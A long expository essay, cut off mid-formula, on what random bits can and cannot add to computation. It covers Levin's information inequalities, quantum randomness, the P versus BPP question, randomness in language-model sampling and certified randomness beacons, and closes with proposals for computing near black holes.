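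He had stated a version for infinite sequences in 1974, without a proof. Vereshchagin (2019) proved the part about random bits in *Proofs of conservation inequalities for Levin's notion of mutual information of 1974*. By this inequality, the chance of learning 100 bits about Omega from a radioactive source is about 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or roughly 8 × 10⁻³¹, up to a constant factor. A superintelligence could not improve on this by processing the clicks more cleverly.

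Levin also proposed a much broader principle, the Independence Postulate. According to this postulate, the output of a physical process shares almost no information with a mathematically defined sequence, beyond what their descriptions already contain. His example of such a pair was the library of all mathematical publications and the set of all true statements of arithmetic with fewer than 10¹⁰ symbols. Unlike the inequalities, which are theorems about computation and chance, the postulate is an unproved claim about nature.

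### Tasks with many right answers

All these results concern problems with a single correct answer. For problems with many acceptable answers, a computer with random bits can do something that no Turing machine can.

One such task is to print, for any given n, an n-bit string that no program shorter than n/2 bits can print. A deterministic program must fail at this for large n, because its own text and the number n, which takes only about log n bits to write down, would together be a short description of the string. But tossing a coin n times almost always works. As Levin puts it, "Algorithms fail, but a set of dice does a perfect job!" There are fewer than 2ⁿᐟ² programs shorter than n/2 bits, so they can print only a tiny share of the 2ⁿ possible strings. For n = 1,000, the chance of failure is below 2⁻⁵⁰⁰, or about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵¹.

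This raised the question of whether choosing axioms at random could complete basic arithmetic, meaning extend it so that every arithmetical statement is settled without contradiction. Gödel's incompleteness theorem says that no program can list axioms that do this, but many such extensions exist, so a random choice might produce one. Levin describes an artificial theory for which this works. No program can complete it, but a program can list pairs of axioms such that choosing one from each pair at random completes the theory with a probability of 99%.

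Random choices fail to produce a consistent completion of arithmetic. Levin cites a 2006 theorem by Frank Stephan that any random sequence from which a program can compute such a completion must also encode the halting problem. By Sacks's theorem, a source of random bits produces such a sequence with probability zero. Levin also proved that every completion, random or not, shares infinite information with a particular sequence of the same kind as Omega. If the Independence Postulate is true, no physical process can produce such a completion.

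The same division appears in tiling problems. Mathematicians have designed finite sets of square tiles with coloured edges that can cover an infinite plane with matching colours, but only in patterns that no program can generate. Dice make it easy to produce a valid pattern for some of these sets but don't help with others.

### Coins with a non-computable bias

The 1956 theorem requires the probability of each outcome to be a computable number, meaning one whose digits a program can print. One half, one third and π/4 are all computable. De Leeuw and colleagues proved that a machine with a coin that lands heads with probability p can list exactly the same sets as a machine with the digits of p written on its tape. If p is not computable, these include sets that no ordinary Turing machine can list.

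The machine finds these digits by tossing the coin and counting heads. As Phillips presents it, the 1956 paper used the first 100ˢ tosses to estimate the digit in position s. Ord and Kieu's *Using biased coins as oracles* gives a lower figure of about 4ⁿ tosses to find p to within 2⁻ⁿ, with at most a one in four chance of error. Each extra binary digit takes four times as many tosses because the typical error shrinks only with the square root of the number of tosses.

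| Binary digits of accuracy | Tosses | Time at a billion tosses a second |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 1 million | 1 millisecond |
| 20 | 1.1 × 10¹² | 18 minutes |
| 30 | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 36 years |
| 40 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 38 million years |

A Geiger counter that supplied a thousand tosses a second would take 36 million years to reach 30 binary digits. Even then, some digits might remain uncertain. For example, if the estimate is 0.0111111, the true value could be slightly more than one half, and every digit after the point would be wrong. In Ord and Kieu's method, tossing continues until the estimate contains both a 0 and a 1 after the required digit, which rules out such a carry.

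How useful the digits are depends on what they encode. If digit n records whether program number n stops, 36 years of tossing would reveal whether each of about 30 programs stops. Omega encodes this information far more compactly, so 30 of its digits could reveal it for up to a billion programs. But to use those digits, the machine would have to run all the programs until the total for those that had stopped reached the value given by the digits. That wait grows faster than any computable function of the number of digits, for the same reason that busy beaver numbers do.

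A radioactive source might act as a coin of this kind. Physics fixes the chance that a given nucleus decays within the next second, but nobody knows whether that chance is computable. A device that recorded whether individual nuclei decayed within a second would slowly reveal its digits. Comparing the lengths of successive intervals between decays does not reveal them, because the odds are even whatever the half-life is. Ord and Kieu argue that, because almost all real numbers are non-computable, it would take a separate physical principle to make every such probability computable.

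That argument is reasonable, but a non-computable probability need not be useful. If nature had in effect picked the probability at random, then by Sacks's theorem the chance that it encodes the halting problem would be zero. To compute a chosen function, an engineer would have to set the probability to a number that encodes that function, which would require either knowing the answers already or finding a law of physics that supplied them. Ord and Kieu considered doing this with qubits, quantum systems that give one of two results when measured. They showed that the probability can vary randomly from qubit to qubit as long as the average is right. But they thought it quite unlikely that anyone could control that average precisely enough, since it depends on every detail of the preparation and on noise from the surroundings. Analogue devices with non-computable constants face much the same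 difficulty.

### Is quantum randomness provably non-computable?

For an ideal coin, a computable infinite sequence of tosses has probability zero but is not impossible. In *Quantum randomness and value indefiniteness*, the mathematician Cristian Calude and the physicist Karl Svozil make a stronger claim about quantum measurements, arguing that certain infinite sequences of results cannot be computable at all. According to *How Random Is Quantum Randomness?* (2009), for example, no quantum experiment could keep producing the binary digits of π forever.

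Calude and Svozil argue that if the measured values are not definite beforehand, no program can print the whole sequence of results. Such a program would give each result in advance, so each measurement would have a definite value before anyone made it.

The evidence that some values are not definite comes from the Kochen–Specker theorem of 1967. The theorem concerns yes-or-no measurements on a quantum system with three distinguishable states. An experimenter can perform certain groups of three measurements together, and exactly one measurement in each group gives "yes". A single measurement can belong to several groups. The theorem rules out assigning an answer to every measurement so that each group contains exactly one "yes" and each measurement has the same answer in all its groups.

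This shows that not all the answers can exist beforehand in this form, but not which ones are missing. A random number generator might happen to use only measurements with definite answers. Abbott, Calude and colleagues (2012) proved in *Strong Kochen-Specker Theorem and Incomputability of Quantum Randomness* that if the system is prepared so that one measurement is certain to give "yes", then specific other measurements cannot have a definite answer. A central step of the proof assumes that two suitably chosen measurements both have the answer "yes". Working through 24 groups then leads to one in which all three answers are "no", which contradicts the rule. They proposed a generator that repeats a measurement that has no definite answer beforehand.

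The conclusion assumes that quantum mechanics is right about the groups of three, that any value existing beforehand does not depend on which other measurements the experimenter makes at the same time, and that a result counts as definite if a program would predict it correctly, even if nobody knows the program. Many physicists would accept the first assumption, but the second is open to dispute. In David Bohm's version of quantum mechanics, which makes the same predictions as the standard one, the positions of the particles and the measuring arrangement together determine every result. So even a perfect experimental record for quantum mechanics would not establish the conclusion. The proof also applies only to specific measurements on three-state systems and does not cover the timing of radioactive decays.

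Success would also not make a quantum generator an oracle for the halting problem, because non-computability is a weak property. If every second bit of a sequence is 0 and the rest come from a fair coin, the sequence is almost certainly non-computable, but it is not random and is almost certainly useless for deciding whether programs stop.

Experiments cannot confirm that a sequence is incomputable, because they produce only finitely many bits. Any finite string is computable, since a program can contain it and print it. *Experimental Evidence of Quantum Randomness Incomputability* (Calude, Dinneen and colleagues, 2010) acknowledges that incomputability is a property of infinite sequences, but presents finite tests as evidence for it. Such tests can find differences between a quantum generator and particular pseudo-random programs, but these differences are weak evidence of incomputability,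 because a slight bias in the hardware could also produce them and a better program might eliminate them.

Later tests were more closely tied to the theory. *Experimentally Probing the Algorithmic Randomness and Incomputability of Quantum Randomness* (2018) used a theorem by Chaitin and Jacob Schwartz about methods that use random choices to test whether a number is prime. With ordinary random bits, these methods have a small chance of wrongly identifying a composite number as prime. Chaitin and Schwartz showed that the errors disappear if the choices come from a long enough string that no program much shorter than the string can print. Quantum bits might therefore do better than pseudo-random ones. Four tests based on this idea found no conclusive evidence of incomputability.

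A short program that reproduced a million bits from a quantum generator would be strong evidence against the claim, although it could still fail to match the next bit. Without such a program, the data are compatible both with true randomness and with a rule that nobody has found. Turing similarly wrote in 1950 that an observer cannot normally tell whether a machine has a random element, because a machine that makes its choices from the digits of π can behave in much the same way.

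## What random bits are useful for

A source of random bits does not let a computer compute any new functions, but almost every computer uses random numbers. These are usually pseudo-random, meaning that a program expands a short starting value, called the seed, into a long sequence. For most purposes, pseudo-random numbers work as well as numbers from a radioactive source. Nearly all the exceptions involve someone else who might learn or guess the seed.

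### Checking a matrix product

A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. The usual method of multiplying two n-by-n matrices A and B takes n³ multiplications of numbers, because each of the n² entries in the product combines a row of A with a column of B. In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds presented a way to check whether a given matrix C equals AB in about n² steps. According to *Efficiently Correcting Matrix Products* (Gasieniec, 2016), the fastest method then known for calculating the product took about n²·⁸¹ steps.

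1. Toss a coin n times to choose a vector v, a column of n entries that are each 0 or 1.
2. Multiply B by v, then multiply A by the result.
3. Multiply C by v.
4. Reject C if the two results differ, and accept it if they agree.

Suppose A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the claimed product C has 51 as its last entry. If v is (0, 1), then Bv is (6, 8) and A(Bv) is (22, 50), while Cv is (22, 51), which exposes the error. If v is (1, 0), both results are (19, 43) and the error goes undetected. Two of the four possible vectors with entries 0 or 1 expose the error.

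A correct C always passes, and a wrong C passes with probability at most one half. If C is wrong, D = AB − C has a non-zero entry, say in row i and column j. Whatever the coin tosses give for the other positions of v, changing the coin for position j from 0 to 1 changes entry i of Dv by that non-zero amount, so at most one of the coin's two outcomes makes entry i zero. A wrong C therefore passes k independent trials with probability at most 2⁻ᵏ.

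Random bits can speed up checking whether the product of two matrices is correct. For 10,000 × 10,000 matrices, recomputing the product by the usual method takes 10¹² steps. A faster check multiplies the two matrices and the claimed product by a random vector of 0s and 1s, then compares the results. Thirty such trials take about 9 × 10⁹ steps, and a wrong product has less than a one-in-a-billion chance of passing them all.

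Thirty vectors fixed in advance would not give this guarantee, because for any list of fewer than n vectors there is a wrong product that passes with all of them. In the example, someone who knew that v would be (1, 0) could write anything in the second column of C. *On Nondeterministic Derandomization of Freivalds' Algorithm* (2018) remarks that the method is so simple that one might expect an equally fast deterministic version to exist. *Matrix Multiplication Verification Using Coding Theory* (2023) calls finding one, or at least a version that needs fewer than n random bits, a key goal of research on removing randomness from algorithms.

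### Why most theorists expect P to equal BPP

Theorists use the class BPP (bounded-error probabilistic polynomial time) to study whether coin tosses ever turn a slow problem into a fast one. It contains the yes-or-no problems that a probabilistic machine can solve in polynomial time with at most a one in three chance of error on every input. Running the machine repeatedly and taking the majority answer reduces the chance of error, to less than one in a trillion with 501 runs.

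The 1956 theorem on computability required only that the right answer have a probability above one half. But if the margin above one half shrinks exponentially as the inputs get longer, a majority vote needs exponentially many runs. *On the works of Avi Wigderson* (2023) notes that theorists use a separate class, PP, for problems with no guaranteed margin.

Every problem in P is also in BPP, since a machine can ignore its random bits. For decades, primality testing seemed like it might be in BPP but not in P. In the 1970s mathematicians found fast randomised tests, when the known deterministic methods took exponential time. In the Miller–Rabin test, for example, a composite number has at most a one in four chance of passing each round, so it passes 20 rounds less than once in a trillion times. In 2002 Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena announced a deterministic test that runs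 in polynomial time. Randomness had made a fast method easier to find, but the problem did not require it. Software still generally uses the randomised tests because they are faster in practice.

Most theorists expect the same to be true of every problem in BPP, largely because of a theorem that Russell Impagliazzo and Avi Wigderson proved in 1997. It rests on an unproved assumption about circuits, which are fixed networks of logic gates that each handle inputs of one length. The assumption is that some problem has both of these properties:

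- A Turing machine can solve it in time 2ᶜⁿ for inputs of length n, where c is a constant.
- For all large n, any circuit that solves it needs at least 2ᵈⁿ gates, where d is a constant above zero.

If at least one exponentially hard problem stays exponentially hard even when a special circuit can be designed for each input length, then P equals BPP.

*Pseudorandomness and Combinatorial Constructions* outlines the proof's two steps. Impagliazzo and Wigderson first turned a problem that is hard in the worst case into one that is hard on average, so that small circuits do barely better than guessing. They then used a generator designed by Noam Nisan and Wigderson about ten years earlier. The generator applies the hard problem to many selections of bits from a short seed, chosen so that any two share few bits. No small circuit can tell the output from coin tosses.

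The seed is short enough that a computer can try every possible value. A program that tosses a million coins has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible runs. If a 30-bit seed could replace the coins, there would be only about a billion runs, and the computer could try them all and take the majority answer. That answer would be right, because otherwise the share of runs giving each answer would differ noticeably between seeds and real coins, and the program with that input built in would be a small circuit that could tell the seeds' output from real coin tosses.

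This evidence is persuasive but depends on unproven assumptions. Impagliazzo notes in *Hardness as Randomness* that nobody has ruled out the opposite extreme, in which BPP contains every problem solvable in exponential time and randomness is almost all-powerful. He also reports an unconditional result that either BPP contains all those problems or every problem in BPP has a deterministic algorithm that takes less than exponential time and works on almost all inputs.

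Proving that P equals BPP is likely to be difficult. According to *Leakage-Resilient Hardness Equivalence to Logspace Derandomization* (2023), even a fast deterministic test of whether two algebraic expressions are equal would establish new lower bounds on circuit size, which theorists have found very hard to prove. Even if P equals BPP, a deterministic method could still be a billion times slower than the randomised one, so programmers would have no reason to stop using random numbers.

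### Hiding choices from an opponent

An opponent who can predict a choice may be able to exploit it. In the game of matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The first player wins a penny from the second if the coins match and loses a penny to the second if they differ.

Suppose the first player shows heads with probability p. A second player who always shows tails wins with probability p and loses with probability 1 − p, gaining an average of 2p − 1 pennies a round. With p = 0.6, that is a fifth of a penny. If p is below ½, the second player can profit by always showing heads instead. The second player has no profitable reply only when p = ½. By the same reasoning, the second player should also show heads with probability ½, and these two mixed strategies form the game's equilibrium.

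Equal frequencies are not enough, however. A player who alternates between heads and tails shows heads half the time but will lose every round once the opponent notices. A player who follows a pseudo-random sequence will also lose a penny every round if the opponent knows the program and the seed, even if the sequence passes every statistical test. If the player uses radioactive decay to choose instead, an opponent who knows everything about the source except when the next decay will happen gains no advantage.

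Secret keys depend on unpredictability in the same way. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and trying them all at 10¹⁸ a second would take about 10 trillion years. But if a program produces the key from the time of day in seconds, an attacker who knows the date has only 86,400 keys to try. Between 2006 and 2008, a faulty version of the encryption library OpenSSL in the Debian operating system generated keys from only 32,768 possible starting values.

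Knowing the program's past output can be as useful as knowing the seed. The Mersenne Twister is the default generator in Python, but anyone who sees 624 consecutive 32-bit outputs can work out its internal state and predict the rest. Cryptographers use generators for which nobody knows a practical attack of this kind. The Nisan–Wigderson generator doesn't meet their needs, because it may take longer to run than the programs it fools, and a cryptographic generator has to withstand opponents with far more computing time than its user.

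No one has proved that any generator meets this standard. If P equals NP with a practical algorithm, no generator does, because an opponent could quickly find a seed that fits the observed output. Even a perfect generator would need a secret seed, which a deterministic program cannot create by itself. Operating systems collect a few hundred unpredictable bits from hardware and stretch them with a cryptographic generator.

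### How language models choose

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) describes the usual way of choosing the next token. The software puts the tokens in a fixed order, draws a pseudo-random number between 0 and 1, and takes the first token at which the running total of the probabilities exceeds that number. If "cat" has probability 0.5, "dog" 0.3 and "rabbit" 0.2, the running totals are 0.5, 0.8 and 1, so a draw of 0.63 selects "dog".

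A setting called temperature controls how even the probabilities are before the draw. A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 1, which raises "cat" from 50% to about 66%. At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the most likely token.

Random choice is useful when a model can try a problem many times and a program can check the answers. If each independent attempt at a proof has a 5% chance of success, 100 attempts have a 99.4% chance of producing at least one correct proof. A model that gave the same answer every time would gain nothing from the other 99 attempts. The attempts only have to differ from one another, so it doesn't matter whether anyone could have predicted them.

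Random tokens do not ensure random decisions, because different chains of reasoning can lead to the same conclusion. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) tested six models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on a version of matching pennies that offers one player a larger prize for matching on an option called Top. At equilibrium this player should still choose Top half the time, because the opponent's prizes have not changed. But when the prize was highest and the models reasoned first, they chose Top in 95 to 99.7% of their replies. An opponent can earn a third more against a player who always chooses Top than at equilibrium. People in an earlier experiment behaved similarly, choosing Top 96% of the time.

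In many of the replies Foster read, the model calculated the equilibrium correctly but still argued for a single option. Foster also removed the opponent and told the models which probabilities to use. When the probabilities were unequal, Haiku and Gemini always chose the more likely option, and Luna did so in all but 6 of 960 replies. With a random-number tool, each model chose the less likely option between 168 and 179 times out of 960, close to the expected 166.

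The tool was less effective in the game because the models had to choose to use it. Gemma 4, an open-weight model, used it in 98% of decisions when the prizes were symmetrical but in only 7% when they were not. Even with the tool available, a well-informed opponent could earn an estimated 4 to 14% more than at equilibrium against four of the six models, though not measurably more against Haiku or Luna.

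Part of the problem may come from the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) found that this training generally made models easier for a deterministic opponent to exploit in games such as rock paper scissors. A better physical source of random bits would not help, because the model's probabilities are too lopsided.

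### Does learning benefit from physical randomness?

Training a neural network usually starts with random weights, because units in a layer that all started with identical weights would normally receive identical corrections and remain copies of one another. Training also uses random numbers to choose the order of the examples and, in some methods, to switch off units temporarily. None of this obviously requires physical randomness, but several groups have looked for a difference between training with physical random numbers and training with pseudorandom ones.

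*On the Effects of Pseudo and Quantum Random Number Generators* (Bird, Ekárt and Faria, 2019) describes an experiment that trained 25 networks with starting weights from a quantum processor and 25 with pseudo-random weights on each of several tasks. The quantum weights improved accuracy by 2.82 percentage points in classifying brain recordings, but by only 0.02 points in recognising handwritten digits. Quantum numbers did slightly worse in another method, based on decision trees. One would expect small differences in both directions from chance and limited samples.

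Heese, Wolter and colleagues (2021), in *On the effects of biased quantum random numbers*, ran a better-controlled comparison of four sources: an IBM quantum computer whose bits were noticeably biased, an unbiased optical quantum source, an ordinary pseudo-random generator, and a pseudo-random generator with a bias like the IBM machine's. Although the IBM bits failed 144 of 162 statistical tests, they found no statistically significant difference between the sources' training results over 31 runs per source on each of three tasks. They did not repeat Bird and colleagues' exact experiments, but argued that any real benefit would probably come from the bias, which a program can imitate.

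A bad pseudo-random generator can worsen a program's results. Antunes (2025), in *The influence of the random numbers quality on the results*, compared seven generators, with 30 runs each. The worst multiplies the previous number by 65,539 and keeps the remainder after division by 2³¹. Its numbers therefore follow a very simple pattern, in which each is six times the last one minus nine times the one before it, up to a multiple of 2³¹. With this generator, one digit-recognition program reached 94.4% accuracy instead of about 97.5%. In a task of balancing a pole on a cart, the average score was 9, compared with 285 to 328 for the four best generators, all of which were deterministic programs. Two other generators scored about 72 on the pole task but matched the best on digit recognition.

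The main evidence on the other side comes from numerical simulation. Antunes reports that Lebedev, Möslein and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of the entropy source on Monte Carlo simulations*, found errors up to 1.89 times smaller with a quantum source in tasks such as estimating π from random points. They compared the quantum source with only two pseudo-random generators. Theory fixes the average error that ideal random points would produce, so a lasting advantage would point to a flaw in those two generators, and a better generator could remove the advantage.

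Some learning tasks may work better with less randomness. *On Using Quasirandom Sequences in Machine Learning for Model Weight Initialization* (2024) tested deterministic sequences that spread numbers more evenly than chance would. In one small network, they raised median accuracy from 55% to 84%, though the benefit depended heavily on the sequence's starting point.

### Certified randomness

When a user receives bits from someone else's device, the supplier might have produced them long ago, or with a program whose seed the supplier knows, and no statistical test of the bits can rule this out. Two recent experiments used quantum physics to provide better evidence.

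In *Certified randomness using a trapped-ion quantum processor* (2025), Liu, Shaydulin and colleagues obtained random bits over the internet from a 56-qubit Quantinuum computer. They sent it pseudo-randomly generated quantum circuits and asked for one 56-bit result from each. Each answer took 2.15 seconds on average. Simulating one circuit exactly would have taken about 100 seconds on all of Frontier, then the world's most powerful supercomputer, so a supplier without a quantum computer could not have faked good answers in time.

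Supercomputers checked the answers by calculating how likely an ideal quantum computer would have been to give each of 1,522 results, chosen at random from 30,010. An ideal quantum computer would score about 1 on this test, and strings unrelated to the circuits would score about 0. The Quantinuum machine scored 0.32, just above the required 0.3.

From this they certified 71,313 bits of min-entropy, so the best possible guess at the full set of answers would be right with probability about 2⁻⁷¹³¹³, apart from a small allowance for error. A final processing step turned the answers into 71,273 nearly uniform bits, or about one bit a second. The circuits required only a 32-bit seed, though the final step used a separate, reusable seed.

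The certificate holds only against a cheat who answers each circuit either with a perfect quantum computer or by running the best known simulation methods on a machine four times as powerful as Frontier. Against a machine six times as powerful as Frontier, the certified amount at the same security level rounds to zero. An unknown shortcut for simulating the circuits could also undermine the certificate. Liu and colleagues accept that these assumptions and the low speed rule out immediate practical use. *Certified randomness amplification by dynamically probing remote random quantum states* (2025) removes the need for perfectly random seeds by using a protocol that can start from weak private randomness.

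The Colorado randomness beacon, CURBy, relies on a Bell test instead of a limit on computing power. The test can be described as a game in which two separated players each receive a random bit and answer with a bit. They win if their answers differ when both received a 1, or if their answers agree otherwise. If their answers are fixed in advance, they can win for at most three of the four combinations of bits they might receive, so they win at most 75% of the time. Players who share entangled particles can win about 85% of the time. Winning more than 75% of the time over a long run therefore shows that the answers were not all fixed in advance, provided that the players could not communicate.

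*Traceable random numbers from a nonlocal quantum advantage* (Kavuri, Palfree et al., 2024) describes how the beacon applies this principle. A laboratory of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology sends entangled photons to two stations 110 metres apart. Each station chooses its measurement at random and records the result before a signal at the speed of light could reveal the other's choice. A run takes about a minute and consists of 15 million trials. If the data contain at least 820 bits of min-entropy, a computer at the University of Colorado extracts 512 nearly uniform bits, with an error bound of 2⁻⁶⁴. In its first 40 days the beacon succeeded in 7,434 of 7,454 attempts and published about 3.8 million bits.

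The laboratory, the university and an outside service that supplies a seed for the extraction produce the bits together. Linked public logs record their steps. Each entry contains a digital fingerprint of earlier ones, so nobody can alter the record without being noticed. The university commits to its method of analysis before the laboratory collects the data.

The certificate assumes that signals cannot travel faster than light, that the choices of measurement are independent of the devices, and that the clocks, distances and recording equipment are reliable. It needs no assumption about how hard any computation is. It does not prove that the results are non-computable or that nature is indeterministic. Bohm's deterministic theory remains possible, although anyone who knew the particle positions well enough to predict the results could use that knowledge to send signals faster than light.

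The beacon publishes its bits, so nobody should use them as secret keys. They are useful for lotteries, jury selection and audits, where everyone needs to know that the organisers did not choose the outcome.

### Replacing the hardware source

If operators replaced a superintelligence's hardware source of random bits with a good pseudo-random generator, the system's ability to write, learn, run simulations and search for proofs should not noticeably change. Freivalds's check would also work as before, unless someone who knew the seed supplied the matrices. Copies of the system searching for the same proof would need different seeds to avoid repeating one another's work, but the operators could simply number the copies and use those numbers as seeds.

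If a system used a pseudorandom generator instead of physical randomness, anyone with a copy of the system, its inputs and its seed could reconstruct its secret keys and predict its moves in matching pennies. Seeding the generator with a few hundred secret bits from hardware would restore most of the protection. But if an intruder then copied the system's memory, they could predict every later output of the generator, whereas a hardware source would keep supplying bits the intruder did not have.

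The hardware would matter more against another superintelligence, which might find a weakness in a pseudo-random generator that human cryptographers consider safe. Encryption with a key that is as long as the message and used only once is secure against any amount of computing power, but only if the key is truly random. A pseudo-random key has no more possible values than its seed, so an opponent with unlimited computing power could try them all.

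The system also could not certify to a distrustful outsider that its bits were fresh, because its operators could have calculated them beforehand. It could no longer print arbitrarily long strings that no program much shorter than the strings themselves can print.

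## Computing near a black hole

A source of random bits does not help a computer decide which programs stop. But if a computer could complete infinitely many steps and someone could then read the result, that person could learn whether any given program stops. General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, appears to allow this near certain black holes, though quantum effects would probably prevent it.

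### Infinitely many steps in one second

The accelerating Turing machine, also called a Zeno machine, completes each step in half the time of the previous one. The mathematician Hermann Weyl discussed the idea in 1927. If the first step takes half a second, the first n steps take 1 − 2⁻ⁿ seconds, so every step is finished within one second. By then the answer square in the halting test should show whether the simulated program stops.

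This argument has a gap. The rules fix the machine's state at every moment before one second, but not at one second itself, because there is no last step. If a machine switches a square between 0 and 1 at every step, it has switched the square infinitely often after one second, and the rules do not determine which value the square then holds. Concluding that the answer square keeps its final value requires an extra assumption, though a natural one, since that square changes at most once. The philosopher Oron Shagrir argues that the machine has no defined state at one second, so nobody could read the answer.

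Joel David Hamkins and Andy Lewis filled the gap with a definition. In their infinite-time Turing machines, a square holds 1 at the end of the infinite run if it held 1 at infinitely many steps, and 0 otherwise. This model is mathematically consistent, but it does not predict what a physical device would do.

A physical Zeno machine would also fail early in its run. During the 50th step, its scanner could move no more than about a quarter of a micrometre, the distance light travels in that time. The 144th step would be shorter than the Planck time, about 5.4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds, and no established theory applies to such short intervals.

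### An endless computation in the observer's past

Relativity suggests a way to complete infinitely many steps without speeding up the computer. Two clocks that part and meet again can record different amounts of time, depending on their motion and the gravity along their routes. The time a clock records along its route is called its proper time. If an observer's route takes much less proper time than a computer's, the observer gets the result of a long computation after a short wait.

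A Malament–Hogarth spacetime contains a path of infinite proper time and a single event q that a signal from any point on the path can reach without exceeding the speed of light. The computer follows the path, so it has infinite time to compute, while the observer travels to q in a finite time.

*A quantum-information-theoretic complement to a general-relativistic implementation of a beyond-Turing computer* (Wüthrich, 2014) traces the idea to a seminar that the logician István Németi gave at Iowa State University in 1987. David Malament described the spacetimes privately to a fellow philosopher, John Earman, in 1988, and Itamar Pitowsky published a related proposal in 1990. Mark Hogarth then generalised Malament's idea and applied it to computability. *Non-Turing Computers and Non-Turing Computability* (Hogarth, 1994) describes the result as a computational supertask, meaning infinitely many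 steps in a finite time. *Relativistic computation* (Andréka, Madarász and colleagues, 2017) contrasts this with quantum computing, which challenges limits on efficiency but not the physical Church–Turing thesis.

Etesi and Németi, in *Non-Turing computations via Malament-Hogarth space-times* (2002), worked out the details for a rotating black hole, the kind that a collapsed rotating star should leave behind. In the standard solution of Einstein's equations, such a hole has two horizons, at radii

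r₊ = m + √(m² − a²) and r₋ = m − √(m² − a²),

where m measures the hole's mass and a its rotation, both as lengths, and a is smaller than m. Nothing that crosses the outer horizon can get back out. The halting test uses the inner horizon.

1. The observer and the computer start together outside the hole. They receive a program and its input, and they agree on a coded signal.
2. The computer stays in a circular orbit and runs the program. In the idealised solution it can orbit forever.
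3. The observer falls into the hole on a path that avoids the singularity and reaches the inner horizon.
4. If the program stops, the computer sends the signal into the hole. Otherwise it keeps running and sends nothing.
5. However late the computer sends the signal, it reaches the observer no later than the inner horizon. If a signal has arrived by then, the program stops. If none has arrived, the program runs forever.

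Both travellers are in free fall, so neither needs an engine. If the hole has the mass of 10 million suns, the fall from the outer horizon to the inner one takes the observer at most about five minutes. But the observer can never send the answer to anyone outside.

The black hole has to rotate or carry an electric charge. If it does neither, r₋ is zero and there is no inner horizon. The observer then hits the singularity and never receives the signals that the computer sends too late.

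Etesi and Németi proved that such an arrangement could settle any question for which an ordinary program can confirm every "yes" answer, along with some harder ones. For example, it could determine whether standard set theory is consistent by having the computer search for a contradiction. Some functions would still be impossible to compute this way, because there are more functions than finite descriptions of experiments.

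Anti-de Sitter space is also a Malament–Hogarth spacetime. It solves Einstein's equations with a negative cosmological constant, whereas the constant in our universe appears to be positive. Another example is flat spacetime with one point removed and time stretched without limit around that point. A computer heading for the missing point would take infinite time to reach it by its own clock.

In all these spacetimes, complete information about the universe at one moment does not determine everything that happens later. A spacetime in which it does is called globally hyperbolic. *A proof of the Geroch-Horowitz-Penrose formulation of the strong cosmic censor conjecture* (2012) uses a generalised definition under which every spacetime that is not globally hyperbolic counts as Malament–Hogarth. The strong cosmic censorship conjecture is that physically realistic spacetimes are globally hyperbolic.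 If that is right, the halting test is impossible even if quantum effects are ignored.

### Objections and replies

Everything the computer emits in its endless future reaches the observer within minutes. Light emitted later therefore arrives with a higher frequency and more energy, and this blueshift has no upper limit. A lamp that the computer left on forever would deliver infinite energy. Etesi and Németi reply that their computer sends at most one short signal, whose energy is finite. But Wüthrich points out that radiation from other sources outside the hole also enters it, and would burn the observer unless those sources faded quickly enough.

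Small disturbances also grow without limit near the inner horizon, so the curvature of spacetime becomes infinite there. Many physicists concluded that nobody could cross it. Etesi and Németi cite calculations by Amos Ori which suggest that a traveller's body would nevertheless stretch by a negligible amount. For a hole of 10 million solar masses, a million years after the disturbance, the stretching would be at most one part in 10⁵⁵. Etesi and Németi accept that the radiation needs more study.

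The signal might also be impossible to detect, because the later the computer sends it, the shorter the pulse that arrives. Wüthrich discusses several remedies from Németi and Dávid, in *Relativistic Computers and the Turing Barrier* (2006):

- The computer could move away from the hole, so that the redshift from its motion cancels the blueshift. This might take unlimited energy and would require perfect synchronisation.
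- A messenger could carry the result into the hole. But the messenger might arrive long after the observer crosses the inner horizon, so an observer who had heard nothing would not know whether a message was on its way.
- The computer could signal by changing how it feeds matter into the hole. It would then need supplies of matter however late the result came.

Wüthrich suggests using a pair of entangled particles instead. The computer would measure its particle if the program stopped. A standard theorem of quantum mechanics implies that the observer could not detect the measurement. Wüthrich argues that the theorem's assumptions may fail in this setting, but he has no working protocol and calls the idea a mere possibility.

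Even with perfect communication, an observer who receives no signal can conclude that the computer runs forever only once they reach the inner horizon, because before then only a finite part of the computer's run lies in their past. The observer cannot detect the horizon by any local measurement, and under mild assumptions no amount of observation can establish the overall structure of spacetime. The observer could watch for the sky to go dark, but would receive the dangerous radiation first. Wüthrich considers this the most serious obstacle apart from the problems of communication.

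The computer also needs unlimited memory and energy, and it must never break down. Wüthrich accepts these requirements as idealisations that known physical laws allow. They are essential, though, because a closed computer with finite memory either stops or starts to repeat itself, so running it forever would add nothing.

Etesi and Németi claimed only that classical general relativity allows such a machine. They acknowledged that quantum effects might rule it out, in particular because black holes are expected to evaporate. A black hole of 10 million solar masses should last roughly 10⁸⁸ years, but many programs run for longer than that before they stop.

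### A quantum limit on the speed-up

In *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity*, Borsten and Kim (2026) argue that quantum effects keep the speed-up finite. They define the time advantage α as the computer's proper time divided by the observer's. Their simplest case has no gravity and relies on the twin paradox, in which a traveller who accelerates away and returns ages less than a twin who stays at home.

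Suppose the observer accelerates at a constant rate a for a proper time τ, while the computer coasts at constant velocity between the same two meeting points. Special relativity gives

α = sinh(x)/x, where x = aτ/2c

and c is the speed of light. The hyperbolic sine, sinh(x), is (eˣ − e⁻ˣ)/2, so α grows almost exponentially with the length of the trip. An observer who accelerated at the strength of Earth's gravity for 20 years would give the computer about 30,000 years.

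So far the time advantage has no limit, because a larger acceleration always increases it. The limit comes from the Unruh effect, a prediction of quantum field theory that an accelerating observer experiences empty space as warm. The temperature is

T = ħa/2πck,

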